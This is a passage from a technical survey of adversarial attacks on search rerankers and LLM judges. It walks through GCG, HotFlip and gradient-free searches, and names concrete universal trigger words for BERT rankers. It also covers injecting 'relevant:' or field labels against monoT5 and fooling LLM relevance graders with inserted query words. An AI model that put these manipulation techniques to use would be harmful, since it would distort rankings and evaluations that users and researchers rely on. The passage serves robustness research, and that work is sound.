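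### Greedy coordinate gradient

The best-known method based on this loop is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to attack chatbots. Like HotFlip, it uses the gradient to make a shortlist of tokens for each position. It then randomly samples single-token swaps from all the shortlists, runs the model on each and keeps the best one. Each round starts with a new gradient.

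*Talking Nonsense* (2024), a study of nonsense prompts that control language models, used typical settings, with a 20-token trigger, a shortlist of 256 replacement tokens for each position, and 1,000 rounds that each tested 256 swaps. Each round therefore tested 5% of the 5,120 shortlisted swaps. The full run took 256,000 exact evaluations but only 1,000 gradient computations.

The beam search described above uses one gradient to make the shortlists for every position, so the gradient is out of date by the last position. GCG changes one token per round, and its gradient always matches the current trigger. Its long shortlists also make it less dependent on how accurate the gradient estimate is. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) goes further by replacing the true gradient with one predicted from the model's internal state during the forward pass, while keeping the exact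 scoring. The paper argues that the gradient only needs to put enough useful tokens on the shortlist.

To find a universal trigger, GCG sums the loss over many prompts. It can also sum over several models if they split text into the same tokens.

Applying GCG to a listwise reranker requires a different objective, because there is no score to raise. *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024) used the search to find added text that steers a language model's list of recommended products towards one target product. In one test, the target went from not being recommended to first place within 100 rounds. The search can also shuffle the list of products in every round, so that the added text works wherever the target appears. This averages over document orders, much as a universal search averages over queries, but the text remains specific to one product and one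 request.

### Relaxing words into mixtures

A different approach makes the words continuous for part of the search. Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, looked for texts that a model judges relevant to a query although they are unrelated to it. They replaced each word in the trigger with a "soft" word, a mixture of the entire vocabulary. At each position $t$ the search stores a number for every word in the vocabulary, in a vector $z_t$, and turns these into weights that add up to 1:

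$$\check c_t = \text{softmax}(z_t / \tau)$$

The model receives the weighted average of the word embeddings. Since the weights vary continuously, the attacker can adjust them with ordinary gradient steps, as with the pixels of an image. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weight is spread across the words. If two words have values of 2 and 1, they get weights of 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, but at a temperature of 0.1 the first gets nearly all the weight.

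Song and colleagues then decoded the mixtures into words with a left-to-right beam search, because choosing only the highest-weighted word at each position works poorly and discards information about the words that came close. At each position, they took the highest-weighted words and ran the model on each, with the words already chosen to its left and the mixtures still to its right. The mixtures stand in for words not yet chosen, which helps with words that only work in combination. If the score could still rise, they turned the decoded text back into slightly blurred weights and repeated both stages.

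The relaxed search outperformed a HotFlip search on Birch, a system that reranks 1,000 news articles by adding a BERT model's scores for individual sentences to a BM25-based score. For each of 50 queries, both searches generated text to insert into irrelevant articles ranked between 900 and 1,000. The relaxed search moved 49.9% of the articles into the top 10 and 86.7% into the top 100, while the HotFlip search moved none into the top 10 and 16.5% into the top 100.

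The HotFlip version was simple, though. It began with one repeated word and swapped words greedily, scoring the top candidates exactly but without beam search. Both searches also excluded the query's own words and the 500 to 2,000 words that the model rated most similar to the query. The result shows that relaxation beat a basic HotFlip search under these strict conditions. Song and colleagues built each inserted text for one query and did not search for a text that works across queries, although the method would allow averaging the score over a batch of queries.

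The method needs the model's weights and must compute gradients through the whole model at every step. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Order-Disorder*, adapted a related search from the same work for attackers without that access. They trained a surrogate BERT ranker on the target's ranked lists and ran the search on the surrogate. Their search, PAT, builds the trigger one word at a time. A language model proposes the next words, a few gradient steps shift its output towards words that raise the score, and a beam search keeps the best results. The objective favours triggers that make the document outscore an anchor, another passage for the same query. *Topic-FlipRAG* reports that both PAT and Song and colleagues' method are much less effective on models other than the one used for the search.

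### Searching with scores alone

A gradient-free search proposes changes to the trigger, runs the model and keeps the changes that raise the score. It doesn't need the model's weights, and it compares triggers by their true scores instead of relying on the HotFlip estimate. But nothing guides the proposals, so the search may try many useless words.

Gradient-free search can also optimise quantities that have no useful gradient. A document's rank, for example, changes in jumps, and most small edits to a text don't change it. *DeRAG* (2025), which attacks retrievers without access to their weights, optimises the rank directly, computed as one plus the number of documents that score higher than the target. However, it adds its suffix to the query, which an attacker who can only publish documents can't change.

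Finding a trigger for a single input can be cheap. *FlipJev* (2026) attacked models that return a fixed type of answer, such as yes or no, with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a set of phrases and keeps the most successful. One set of tests tried to flip the answer for individual emails. Its 28 searches used 47,183 queries and cost $2.48, or about 1,700 queries and nine cents each. Eleven of them found a suffix that reliably flipped the answer. The starting phrase had a large effect. One wording worked in all three searches that used it, and another worked in none of three. By contrast, Wallace and colleagues found that the start made little difference to a gradient search, though the tasks and models also differ.

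A universal search needs more model runs because each phrase must be scored on every pair in the batch. With 32 pairs, 1,700 phrases would require about 54,000 runs. That is manageable on the attacker's own copy of a ranker, but on a live search engine it would require a very large number of searches and page edits.

*Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) offers a rare comparison of gradient-free and gradient search for universal phrases, tested on language models that grade texts, a task close to pointwise and pairwise reranking. It first found phrases with an iterative greedy search, which needs no gradients, and then tried to improve them with GCG, which uses gradients. On judges that compare two texts, the phrases had room to improve, but GCG hardly changed their average rank, which went from 7.96 to 7.88 in one test and from 3.16 to 3.18 in the other, where 1 is best for the attacker. On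 judges that score each text separately, the phrases already ranked almost first, and GCG made them worse, from 1.03 to 2.42 and from 1.07 to 3.56. These results don't show how well GCG would do from scratch, but they do show that access to gradients doesn't guarantee a stronger universal phrase.

### What each search costs

| Search | What the attacker needs | Main work in one round |
|---|---|---|
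| HotFlip with beam search | Weights | One gradient per pair, then exact scores for the shortlist at every position |
| GCG | Weights | One gradient per pair, then exact scores for a random sample of swaps |
| Continuous relaxation | Weights | Many gradient steps, then a beam search with exact scores |
| PAT | Ranked lists from the target, and a surrogate trained on them | Gradient steps and a beam search on the surrogate |
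| Gradient-free | Scores, ranks or answers | Exact scores only, for many proposals |

The running time depends at least as much on the target as on the method. Li and colleagues needed about four hours on one graphics processor to build a 50-token passage with the original HotFlip code, which tests 100 candidates in each of up to 5,000 rounds. Most of that time went into computing a gradient for every query. They cut the total to 15 minutes by replacing the batch of queries with the average of their vectors. This caused little loss of success overall, but results varied far more from run to run when only one passage was planted.

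A bi-encoder scores a passage by the dot product of its vector and the query's vector, so the passage's average score over many queries equals its score for the average query vector. A trigger search can therefore use that one vector in place of all the queries. A cross-encoder has no separate query vector, so the search needs a forward and backward pass for each query-passage pair.

Searches against LLM rerankers are slower still. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) reports times on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, for three searches that build a separate text for each query. STS, which is based on GCG, took about 18 minutes per query for 1,000 rounds. StealthRank, which uses Langevin dynamics to add random noise to gradient steps on a continuous version of the text, took 28 minutes for 1,000 rounds. RAF, which makes a shortlist and scores it exactly for one token at a time, took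 40 minutes for 600 rounds. Two methods that only run models forwards took about four hours in total for a sample of 200 queries, or little more than a minute per query. The tests used a sample because, at 18 minutes each, the full set of 1,294 queries would have taken one processor 16 days for each of the four test settings.

### Comparing the searches on LLM rerankers

RAF, the slowest of these searches, did best in a direct test by its designers. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) compared it with STS and StealthRank on four open-weight language models and three product categories. Each method added 30 tokens to a target product's description. Without added text, the average rank should be about 5.5, and lower is better.

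RAF achieved average ranks between 2.36 and 5.33, the best of the three methods in all twelve combinations. STS, which is based on GCG, averaged worse than 5.5 in all twelve, so its text did not promote the product at all in this test. StealthRank averaged worse than 5.5 in seven. Earlier evaluations always placed the target product last in the list, but Xing and colleagues shuffled the order each time, so a text that depended on the product's position could no longer succeed.

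RAF's advantage can't be credited to its search alone. It uses a long shortlist of 512 tokens per position, picks among the scored candidates with some randomness to avoid getting stuck, and also rewards fluent text, which changes the words it can choose. All three searches produced text for particular products, so their relative performance may not carry over to a phrase meant for any document and query.

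Software details can also decide such a comparison. *GEO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of ranking manipulation, ran the published StealthRank code unchanged and found that it wraps Llama 3.1 in the prompt format of an older model, Llama 2, during the search. The gradients are therefore computed on a prompt that a normal Llama 3.1 reranker would never receive. A weak result may come from this mismatch, so it is weak evidence of how easily the reranker can be manipulated.

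## Words that raise scores for any query in BERT rankers

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a few fixed words can change document rankings for queries on many subjects. They searched for both universal and query-specific trigger words on the same BERT rankers.

### The experiment

They fine-tuned BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, separately on ClueWeb09 pages and MS MARCO passages. They attacked the ClueWeb09 ranker using 200 queries. For the MS MARCO ranker, they used 1,000 random queries from the development set and 200 from the TREC test set. Measuring a change in rank doesn't require relevance judgments, so they could include TREC queries that NIST assessors never judged.

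Each query had 100 candidates. Wang and colleagues counted the top 50 as relevant and the rest as non-relevant, then sampled ten documents from each half. They tried to lower the high-ranked documents and raise the low-ranked ones, using 2,000 documents in each direction for ClueWeb09 and 12,000 for MS MARCO. A page at rank 60 counts as non-relevant but may answer the query well, so raising it isn't always a mistake. The results measure how easily the order changes more than how often a useless page beats a useful one.

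The triggers went at the start of the document and were five tokens long for ClueWeb09 and three for MS MARCO. The baseline adds the same number of random tokens to measure how much a document moves just from having odd text in front of it.

### How far the documents moved

Each result is a normalised rank shift, which is the distance a document moved divided by the greatest distance it could have moved. The last column below gives the universal results as approximate ranks.

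| Collection | Direction | Universal trigger | Query-specific trigger | Average rank before and after, universal trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, 3 tokens | Promotion | 0.89 | 0.97 | 75.5 to about 9 |
| MS MARCO, 3 tokens | Demotion | 0.81 | 0.94 | 25.5 to about 86 |
| ClueWeb09, 5 tokens | Promotion | 0.63 | 0.81 | 75.5 to about 29 |
| ClueWeb09, 5 tokens | Demotion | 0.84 | 0.86 | 25.5 to about 88 |

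Documents drawn evenly from ranks 51 to 100 start at rank 75.5 on average and can rise by 74.5 places. If documents at every starting rank cover the same share of the distance to rank 1, the query-specific trigger on MS MARCO gives a final rank of about 3. Wang and colleagues likewise write that three words lift passages from below rank 50 into the top three.

Both kinds of trigger moved documents significantly further than random tokens did, though the text gives no figure for the random baseline. The universal trigger was less effective than the query-specific one in all four comparisons. The gap was smallest (0.02) for demotion on ClueWeb09 and largest (0.18) for promotion on the same collection.

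The difference between the two promotion results matters to a website owner because ninth place is on the first page of most search engines, while few users would scroll to 29th place. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger shifts on MS MARCO to its shorter texts, which make the ranker more sensitive to a few added words.

If their code ignores the direction of a move, as the printed formula does, the weaker results are somewhat too high. The error is limited because a document at rank 75 can fall by only 25 places, about a third as far as it can rise.

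### The figures of 63 and 84 places

The survey by Anand and colleagues, who include all three of the experiment's authors, gives numbers that look different. It reports that one universal trigger promotes a document by 63 ranks on average across all queries and that another demotes a document by 84. It does not name the collection.

The figures almost certainly refer to ClueWeb09. They match its normalised shifts of 0.63 and 0.84, and both triggers have five tokens, the length that Wang and colleagues used on ClueWeb09 but not on MS MARCO. The demoting trigger also begins with "acceptable", which they list among the universal tokens for ClueWeb09.

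If so, 63 and 84 are percentages of the greatest possible move, and the survey has presented them as places. An average fall of 84 places is impossible, because documents drawn evenly from the top 50 can fall by only 74.5 places on average. The actual shifts would be about 47 places up and 63 places down (the repeated 63 is a coincidence). Wang and colleagues are also imprecise about the units, writing that five tokens cause rank shifts of "around 80" on ClueWeb09.

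Anand and colleagues add that demoting relevant documents appears easier than promoting low-ranked ones. This holds for ClueWeb09, but on MS MARCO the universal trigger moved documents 89% of the possible distance up the ranking and 81% of the possible distance down. The two tests differ in both collection and trigger length, so it is hard to say which caused the reversal.

### Length and position

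On ClueWeb09, Wang and colleagues varied the trigger's length from one to 20 tokens. One token at the start of the page produced 46% of the greatest possible shift, seven tokens produced more than 90%, and 20 came close to the maximum. The gains flattened after about five tokens.

Promotion and demotion were about equally strong in this test. This suggests that the test used query-specific triggers, since five-token universal triggers had very different effects when promoting and demoting documents. It is therefore unclear how a universal trigger's effect grows with its length.

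They also compared six positions for a five-token trigger on ClueWeb09: the start, the middle, the end of the text that fits within BERT's input limit, random places, and the places where the original tokens had the highest or lowest gradients. The start gave much larger shifts than any other position, including the high-gradient places, where one might expect the ranker to be most sensitive. They suspect that BERT rankers give more weight to a document's opening words, but left the question to later work.

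A newer test found that the start of a document isn't always the best place to add a word. Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *One Word is Enough*, added one word to passages that a BERT ranker had ordered, choosing the word closest in meaning to the query as a whole. Putting the word at the start improved the passage's rank in 57% of cases on the 2019 TREC queries and 44% on the 2020 queries. They then used gradients to pick 20 promising positions in each passage, tried the word at each and kept the best. This raised the success rates to 91% and 87%, and the average gain from 8.2 to 13.0 places in 2019 and from 4.2 to 9.5 in 2020.

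The two studies are compatible. Wang and colleagues used the same placement rule for every document, and the start worked best. Karmakar and colleagues could choose a different position each time, and picking the best of 20 attempts would help even if the differences between positions were due to chance. The single rule matters more for a universal trigger, because an attacker wants to paste it into any page without running the ranker.

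### The words themselves

The universal promoting trigger for ClueWeb09 consists of "hinduism", "earthquakes", "childbirth", "tornadoes" and "Wikipedia". The universal demoting trigger consists of "acceptable", "competition", "rayon", "favour" and the word fragment "kei".

The query-specific search ran separately for each query, yet it chose some of the same tokens repeatedly. Wang and colleagues list the five tokens it chose to demote the top-ranked page for each of 40 ClueWeb09 queries, which range from "keyboard reviews" to "lymphoma in dogs". The word "acceptable" is among the five for 19 queries. Others, such as "competition" and "rayon", also recur, and several are British spellings, such as "favour", "recognised" and "programme".

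To check whether this depended on position, they had the search replace the tokens with the highest gradients instead of adding tokens at the start. "Acceptable" came up again, which they interpret as a sign that the word lowers a document's score wherever it appears. However, it came up for only 7 of the 40 queries, so the preference for it was much weaker away from the start.

They then built a demoting trigger without further search, using the five tokens that the query-specific search had chosen most often. Adding it to the top-ranked documents lowered them by 83 positions on average, slightly more than the 79 for the universal search. The unit may again be a percentage, since documents spread over the top 50 can't fall that far. The universal search had probably stopped at a trigger that no single swap improved, so the results in the table may understate what five fixed tokens can do.

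Promotion is harder to interpret because about half of the chosen tokens were query words. Wang and colleagues regard this as a sanity check on their method. Among the rest, words about natural disasters, such as "tornadoes" and "hurricane", recurred for many queries. The recurring tokens on both collections included words about nature, religion, ethnicity and medicine. Medical words were more prominent on MS MARCO, and words about religion and nature were slightly more prominent on ClueWeb09.

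Some of the queries were on these subjects, so the words could be ordinary evidence of relevance. Wang and colleagues identified by hand 8 ClueWeb09 queries about nature, 14 about ethnicity and about 24 about diseases, which is about 46 of 200 queries, or 23%, if none of them overlap. Even if the universal trigger moved every document for those queries as far as possible, the remaining queries would need an average shift of about 0.52 for the overall average to reach 0.63. Topical overlap therefore can't explain most of the effect, although some queries about cities or hotels also returned many pages about nature and religion.

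### Would the words work on other queries?

The universal tokens may be partly fitted to the queries used to find them, since Wang and colleagues describe no separate test set and the guide to their published code doesn't mention one. Their effect seems unlikely to drop much on similar queries, because five tokens can hardly encode the peculiarities of 2,000 query-document pairs. The word "acceptable" also turned up in separate searches, which suggests a general effect. The tokens may not work as well on different kinds of queries, such as long questions in a specialised field.

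The evidence also comes from a single architecture. The two rankers were trained on different collections but started from the same pretrained BERT-base, so a word that raises scores in both may work because of what they share. The paper doesn't report how well either one ranks documents, so it is unclear whether a better-trained ranker would be as easy to manipulate. Wang and colleagues leave more diverse models to future work.

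Liu and colleagues obtained much smaller gains from a similar search. They used HotFlip to build five-token triggers for groups of related queries, and attacked a BERT ranker without access to its weights. The triggers raised documents by an average of 8.5 places on MS MARCO and 6.0 on ClueWeb09, and none of the documents entered the top 10. Adding random words from the same query group raised documents by 32.6 and 23.6 places.

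A trigger for a few related queries should be easier to find than one for 200 unrelated ones, so the task doesn't explain the gap. The most likely reason is a difference in access to the model. Liu and colleagues computed gradients on a surrogate model, while Wang and colleagues computed them on the ranker under attack. HotFlip was also only a baseline in the newer study, so the researchers had less reason to tune it.

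### Tests on newer cross-encoders

Later studies have tested other rerankers mostly with query-specific triggers, so they can't confirm or refute the universal result. Karmakar and colleagues, for example, add a single word that depends on the query. They found that documents ranked roughly 40th to 80th were the most vulnerable, possibly because higher-ranked documents already score near the maximum and lower-ranked ones are too far from the query's subject for one word to help. Wang and colleagues promoted documents from ranks 51 to 100, which cover most of that range, so their average might be lower for documents from deeper in a list of 1,000.

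Gradient attacks still work on a more recent model. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, as a reranker that gives each query-passage pair one score. For each TREC query, they took three passages that assessors had graded irrelevant and swapped their tokens one at a time, using HotFlip to propose replacements. They counted an attack as successful only if the passage ranked first among the 100 candidates, and 97.9% of attacks succeeded.

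Reaching first place took about 62 edits on average, enough to rewrite much of a paragraph, while the BERT experiment added three to five tokens. But the BERT experiment aimed for a large average rise, which is an easier target, so the higher number of edits doesn't show that the newer model is more robust.

In the same study, Tamber and colleagues inserted random sentences unrelated to the query, taken from MS MARCO and Wikipedia, into passages with the highest relevance grade. The reranker scored the altered passage higher than the original in 21.1% of cases, counting increases of any size. The researchers did not optimise the sentences or test whether the same ones raised scores across many passages and queries, as a universal trigger would.

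## Relevance words injected against monoT5

Wang and colleagues needed a BERT ranker's gradients to find that words such as "earthquakes" and "Wikipedia" raise a page's score. An attacker who targets monoT5 can skip that search, because the ranker's prompt is public and contains the words that the score depends on.

### Why the prompt suggests the words

monoT5's prompt, which ends in "Relevant:", marks off the query and the document with ordinary English words where BERT uses a special token. Anyone can type those words into a web page, along with the "true" whose probability serves as the score.

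Parry and colleagues tried to exploit this in three ways. Pre-emption puts a relevance label followed by "true" in the document. Language models tend to continue a text consistently, so the model may give the same answer when it meets the label again at the end. Stuffing repeats "true" in the document, which may also make it a likelier next word. In the rewriting attack, an LLM works the same words into ordinary sentences, where a filter is less likely to catch them. They illustrate all three on the earlier flea passage.

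| Change to the flea passage | Probability of "true" | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | |
| Pre-emption: one relevance label at the start | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Stuffing: "true" repeated at the start | 0.46 | 1.9 |
| Rewriting: "true" and "relevant" worked into the sentences | 0.33 | 1.4 |

The template's words are the same for every query, so any effect they have should not depend on what the user typed. That makes them natural candidates for a universal trigger. The attacker can also take a shortlist of phrases from the prompt instead of computing one with a gradient search. They then only have to try a handful of phrases on a copy of the model, or guess.

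A single passage is an illustration, however, and the larger test contradicts part of it.

### The test

Parry and colleagues used monoT5 to rerank the top 1,000 BM25 results for each TREC query from 2019 and 2020. They tested the small, base, large and 3B versions of the model, the last with about three billion parameters. Their 21 words and phrases fall into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Purpose |
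|---|---|---|
| Prompt words | "true", "false", "relevant:" | Test the attack itself |
| Control words | "information:", "bar", "baz" | Test whether other text of the same length does as well |
| Synonyms | "pertinent", "important" | Get past a filter that looks for "relevant" |
| Sub-words | "relevantly", "irrelevant" | Hide the prompt word inside a longer one |

They inserted each phrase one to five times at the start of the passage, at the end or at a random place, which makes 15 settings per phrase. The table gives the mean rank change for some of the phrases on the 2019 queries. A positive number means passages rose.

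| Phrase | Small | Base | Large | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "true" | +1.0 | −9.1 | −3.7 | +0.8 |
| "false" | +1.3 | −0.8 | +6.7 | +2.1 |
| "relevant:" | +12.8 | +63.6 | +14.8 | −4.3 |
| "relevant: true" | +5.4 | +31.1 | +4.7 | −5.1 |
| "relevant: false" | +4.2 | +47.4 | +9.0 | −3.1 |
| "information:" (control) | +111.7 | +57.4 | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| "information: baz" (control) | +11.4 | +31.0 | +8.6 | +62.1 |
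| "pertinent" | −0.3 | −4.7 | −2.4 | −6.5 |
| "important" | −1.7 | −5.2 | +0.8 | +42.3 |
| "irrelevant" | −1.4 | +30.5 | −3.8 | −7.1 |

The paper's headline claims, a 78% success rate and an average gain of over 63 places, come from repeating "relevant:" five times at the start of a document, with the base model as the ranker. No other prompt phrase did as well on any model size. Averaged over the four sizes, "relevant:" raised documents by about 22 places in 2019 and 21 in 2020.

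A gain of 63.6 places is also only about 13% of the possible distance, since passages spread evenly over 1,000 ranks can rise by about 500 places on average. A typical passage would move from about rank 500 to rank 437, where users would still be unlikely to see it. Wang and colleagues' universal triggers covered 63% to 89% of the possible distance, but their attack had access to gradients and promoted only passages from the lower half of a 100-document list.

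### Does the passage pre-empt the verdict?

On the base model, injecting "true" lowered passages by 9.1 places and improved the rank of only 22% of them. "False" did better than "true" on all four model sizes in both years. These results don't fit the idea that a label in the document determines monoT5's judgment, since "true" should then raise a passage and "false" should lower it.

Adding "true" or "false" to the label also weakened it. On the base model, with every phrase repeated five times at the start, "relevant:" alone gained 63.6 places, "relevant: false" gained 47.4 and "relevant: true" gained 31.1. Parry and colleagues accept that their results contradict the pre-emption idea. They write that the negative label beat the positive one in all cases, but their figures show this only for the three larger models. On the smallest, the positive label was ahead by up to 1.2 places.

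One possible reason is that training taught monoT5 not to copy label words from the passage. A training passage containing the word "true" could still be non-relevant, which made "false" the correct output, so copying would have helped little. This is a guess that nobody has tested on these models.

The control phrases are stronger evidence against the theory. Five of them ("bar", "baz", "information:" and the two combinations) contain no word from the prompt. Their average gains can be compared with those of the five prompt phrases in the table above.

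| 2019 queries | Small | Base | Large | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five prompt phrases | +4.9 | +26.4 | +6.3 | −1.9 |
| Average of five control phrases | +28.7 | +24.6 | +5.7 | +19.3 |

The controls did about as well as the prompt phrases on two model sizes and much better on the other two. In both years, the best single phrase was a control on three of the four sizes. The largest gain overall, 111.7 places with a success rate of 87%, came from "information:" on the small model.

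On the base model, five of the six two-part phrases gained between 28 and 32 places, whether the first part was "relevant:" or "information:" and whether the second was "true" or a nonsense word. The nonsense words did little by themselves on this model ("bar" −3.5, "baz" +6.6). The successful phrases all begin with what looks like a field label and a colon, as on a form or a product page, and monoT5 may be responding to that format. The published results don't include "information" or "relevant" without the colon, so the effect of the word can't be separated from that of the punctuation.

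That pattern does not hold for the 3B model. In 2019, labels followed by "true" or "false" lowered passages by 3 to 5 places, while labels followed by a nonsense word raised them by 15 to 62. The largest model may have learned to give less weight to "true" and "false", though nonsense words still easily changed its rankings.

A word's meaning is also a poor predictor of its effect in the other groups. "Pertinent", the closest synonym of "relevant" on the list, lowered passages on all four model sizes in 2019. "Important" raised passages by 42.3 places on the 3B model but lowered them by 5.2 on the base model. "Irrelevant" means the opposite of "relevant" but still raised passages by 30.5 places on the base model, presumably because it contains "relevant". On the 3B model, all four sub-words lowered passages.

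The experiment shows that short phrases unrelated to the query can promote passages for many queries, but it gives little support to the explanation that inspired it. An attacker who reasoned from the prompt alone would have picked "true", which was nearly useless, and missed "information:".

### The best of fifteen settings

Each published figure comes with the position and number of repetitions that produced it, and these differ from phrase to phrase. Phrases that helped a lot mostly appear with five repetitions, while phrases that hurt mostly appear with one, the setting in which they would do the least harm. Parry and colleagues almost certainly reported only the best of the 15 settings for each phrase and model, which would explain this pattern. They don't say so outright in the table, but their plot of repetitions uses the settings with the highest mean rank change.

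Picking the best of many settings inflates the measured gain, even if the phrase has no effect. Suppose chance alone makes the measured change in each setting vary around zero with a standard deviation of 3 places. The best of 15 independent settings would then show a gain of about 5 places on average. The real settings reuse the same queries and passages, so their errors tend to be correlated and the inflation should be smaller. Chance could therefore explain many of the small gains in the table, but it is unlikely to explain the gains of 63.6 or 111.7.

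The asterisks for statistical significance don't establish which small gains are real. The table marks changes as small as 0.2 places as significant because the test uses tens of thousands of query-document pairs. But pairs that share a query aren't independent, and there are only 43 queries in one year and 54 in the other. Results also varied between the two years: on the large model, "information: bar" gained 28.2 places in 2019 and 52.8 in 2020.

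The 2020 results aren't a clean check either, because the researchers don't explain how they chose the settings. Each phrase has the same setting in both years, so they either chose it using both sets of queries or chose it using one set and reused it for the other. The 2020 figures would be a fair test if the researchers chose the settings using the 2019 queries alone.

The settings also differ systematically. Parry and colleagues found that all sizes of monoT5 tended to penalise words added at the end of a passage, while words added at the start mostly helped. If a phrase gained 60 places at the start and lost 20 at the end, the table would show only the +60. The figures therefore measure how far a phrase can move a passage when the attacker knows the best placement for that model. Anyone can find the best placement for the public version of monoT5 by running it, but an attacker facing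 a privately retrained version would have to guess, and would probably gain less.

This problem affects comparisons between phrases less, since each phrase was tried in 15 settings. A negative figure is also more informative than a positive one. For "relevant:" on the 3B model, even the setting chosen as best lowered passages by 4.3 places in 2019 and raised them by only 0.2 in 2020.

### Rewriting passages with a language model

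A passage that opens with "relevant:" five times is easy to spot, so Parry and colleagues asked two LLMs, ChatGPT and the small open model Alpaca, to hide relevance words in natural text. The LLMs either paraphrased the whole passage to include words such as "relevant" and "true", or wrote a one-sentence summary containing those words to go before the original passage. For each method, Parry and colleagues wrote five candidate instructions and kept the one that worked best on 1,000 query-document pairs from the 2019 data, a dataset that also served as a test set.

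Most of the gains were between about 0.5 and 3 places. ChatGPT's paraphrases gave the best result for the base model on the 2019 data, a gain of 3.0 places with a success rate of 56%. The attack was weaker on the larger models, and ChatGPT's paraphrases made no significant difference on the 3B version. Using ChatGPT cost less than five euros in total.

Part of the gap between 3 places and 63 comes from scale. The rewriting test appears to have covered only the top 100 passages, which can rise by about 50 places on average. A gain of 3.0 is then 6% of the possible distance, compared with 13% for the best prompt phrase. Rewriting still did worse, probably for several reasons. An LLM that writes a natural sentence uses each word once or twice, while the strongest injections repeated a phrase five times at the very start. The label format, with its colon, is lost in running prose. Passages near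 the top of the list also move less, whatever is added to them.

It is also unclear how much of the small gain comes from the hidden words, because Parry and colleagues report no control in which the LLM rewrote the passages without adding them. Summaries raised passages by 2 to 4 places even under BM25, which adds nothing to the score for words outside the query, so some of the benefit probably came from restating the content. Paraphrases lowered passages by 14 to 27 places under BM25, apparently because the LLM replaced words that the query contained. A paraphrased page might therefore never reach the reranker.

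### The effect on search quality

A content provider cares about the rank of one page, but a search company cares about whether users still find good results. Parry and colleagues measured this with two scores, precision@10 and nDCG@10. Precision@10 is the share of the first ten results that are relevant. nDCG@10, the measure used earlier to compare rerankers, is short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. In a common form, it starts from

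$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where $g_i$ is the assessors' grade for the result at position $i$. The divisor is 1 at the first position, 1.58 at the second and 2 at the third, so a good result counts for less the lower it stands. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives nDCG@10, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. (Some versions replace $g_i$ with $2^{g_i}-1$, which gives more weight to the top grade.)

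Suppose a query has only two relevant passages, with grades 3 and 2, and the ranker places them first and second, ahead of an irrelevant one. The DCG is 3 + 1.26 = 4.26 and the nDCG is 1. The nDCG falls to 0.94 if a trigger lifts the irrelevant passage to second place, and to 0.68 if the passage reaches first place.

Parry and colleagues then simulated two extremes. In the worst case, only the non-relevant passages carry triggers, and in the best case, only the relevant ones do. For each passage, they used the injection that raised it the most, a choice no real attacker could make so precisely. The monoT5 results were as follows.

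| Measure | Triggers in non-relevant passages only | No triggers | Triggers in relevant passages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10, 2019 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| nDCG@10, 2020 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Precision@10, 2019 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Precision@10, 2020 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

In the worst case, precision@10 fell by 0.05 in both years, or an average of one relevant result lost from the top ten for every two queries. The drop was noticeable but not severe, even though every non-relevant passage in the list carried its own best trigger. The measures only reflect changes in the top ten, so a passage that climbs from rank 500 to rank 400 doesn't affect them.

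In the worst case, nDCG@10 on the 2020 queries was 0.04 lower than for the untouched results, and precision@10 was 0.05 lower. The paper presents the damage as larger by using the gap between the best and worst cases, which was 0.08 in nDCG@10 and 0.11 in precision@10. It compares this gap with the gain of about 0.08 that BERT brought to search when it arrived. But both cases are hypothetical extremes, and BERT's gain was in mean reciprocal rank, a different measure.

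These figures cover only the phrases tested, and a phrase found by gradient search might do more harm. But some of the promoted passages may deserve a better rank, since all the passages in the monoT5 test came from BM25's results for the query and so shared words with it. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) distinguishes attacks that raise low-ranked passages, which may still be on topic, from attacks that promote arbitrary content.

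Triggers can also distort comparisons between rankers. On the 2019 queries, monoT5 had slightly lower precision@10 than the BERT-style cross-encoder ELECTRA (0.79 against 0.80), but higher precision@10 (0.85 against 0.83) when only relevant passages contained triggers.

### Relevance claims and LLM graders

Parry and colleagues warned that the same weakness could affect LLMs that grade relevance in place of human assessors. Researchers use these grades to build test collections and train new rankers. The grading prompt usually defines each grade, so a passage can include the top grade's definition as a description of itself. That description fits any query, as "relevant:" did in the monoT5 test.

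Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, tested this on nine models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. For each of 53 TREC queries, they made a nonsense passage of 100 words drawn at random from a collection of American English. They also collected real passages that both the human assessors and the LLM had judged irrelevant. The correct grade for every passage was 0, regardless of what was inserted.

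The universal claim, a sentence at the start that repeated the definition of the top grade, mostly failed. Every larger model except Command-R+ gave all the nonsense passages a 0. The larger models made some mistakes on the real passages, but fewer than when Alaofi and colleagues inserted the query's words.

Query words were more effective than the universal text in this test, as query-specific text was in Wang and colleagues' BERT experiment. When the query was placed once at a random point in the nonsense passages, GPT-4 gave about 26% of them the top grade with a short, plain prompt. It made fewer such mistakes with two longer prompts, one of which asked it to explain its reasoning. On the real irrelevant passages, GPT-4 raised more of the grades, but mostly only to 1. GPT-4o resisted the nonsense passages well.

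Alaofi and colleagues compared each model's agreement with human assessors to its average error on the manipulated passages. For inserted query words, the correlation was −0.68, so models that agreed more with humans tended to be harder to fool. But this leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and a model can seem as reliable as a person in standard quality checks on ordinary passages while still giving top scores to incoherent text.

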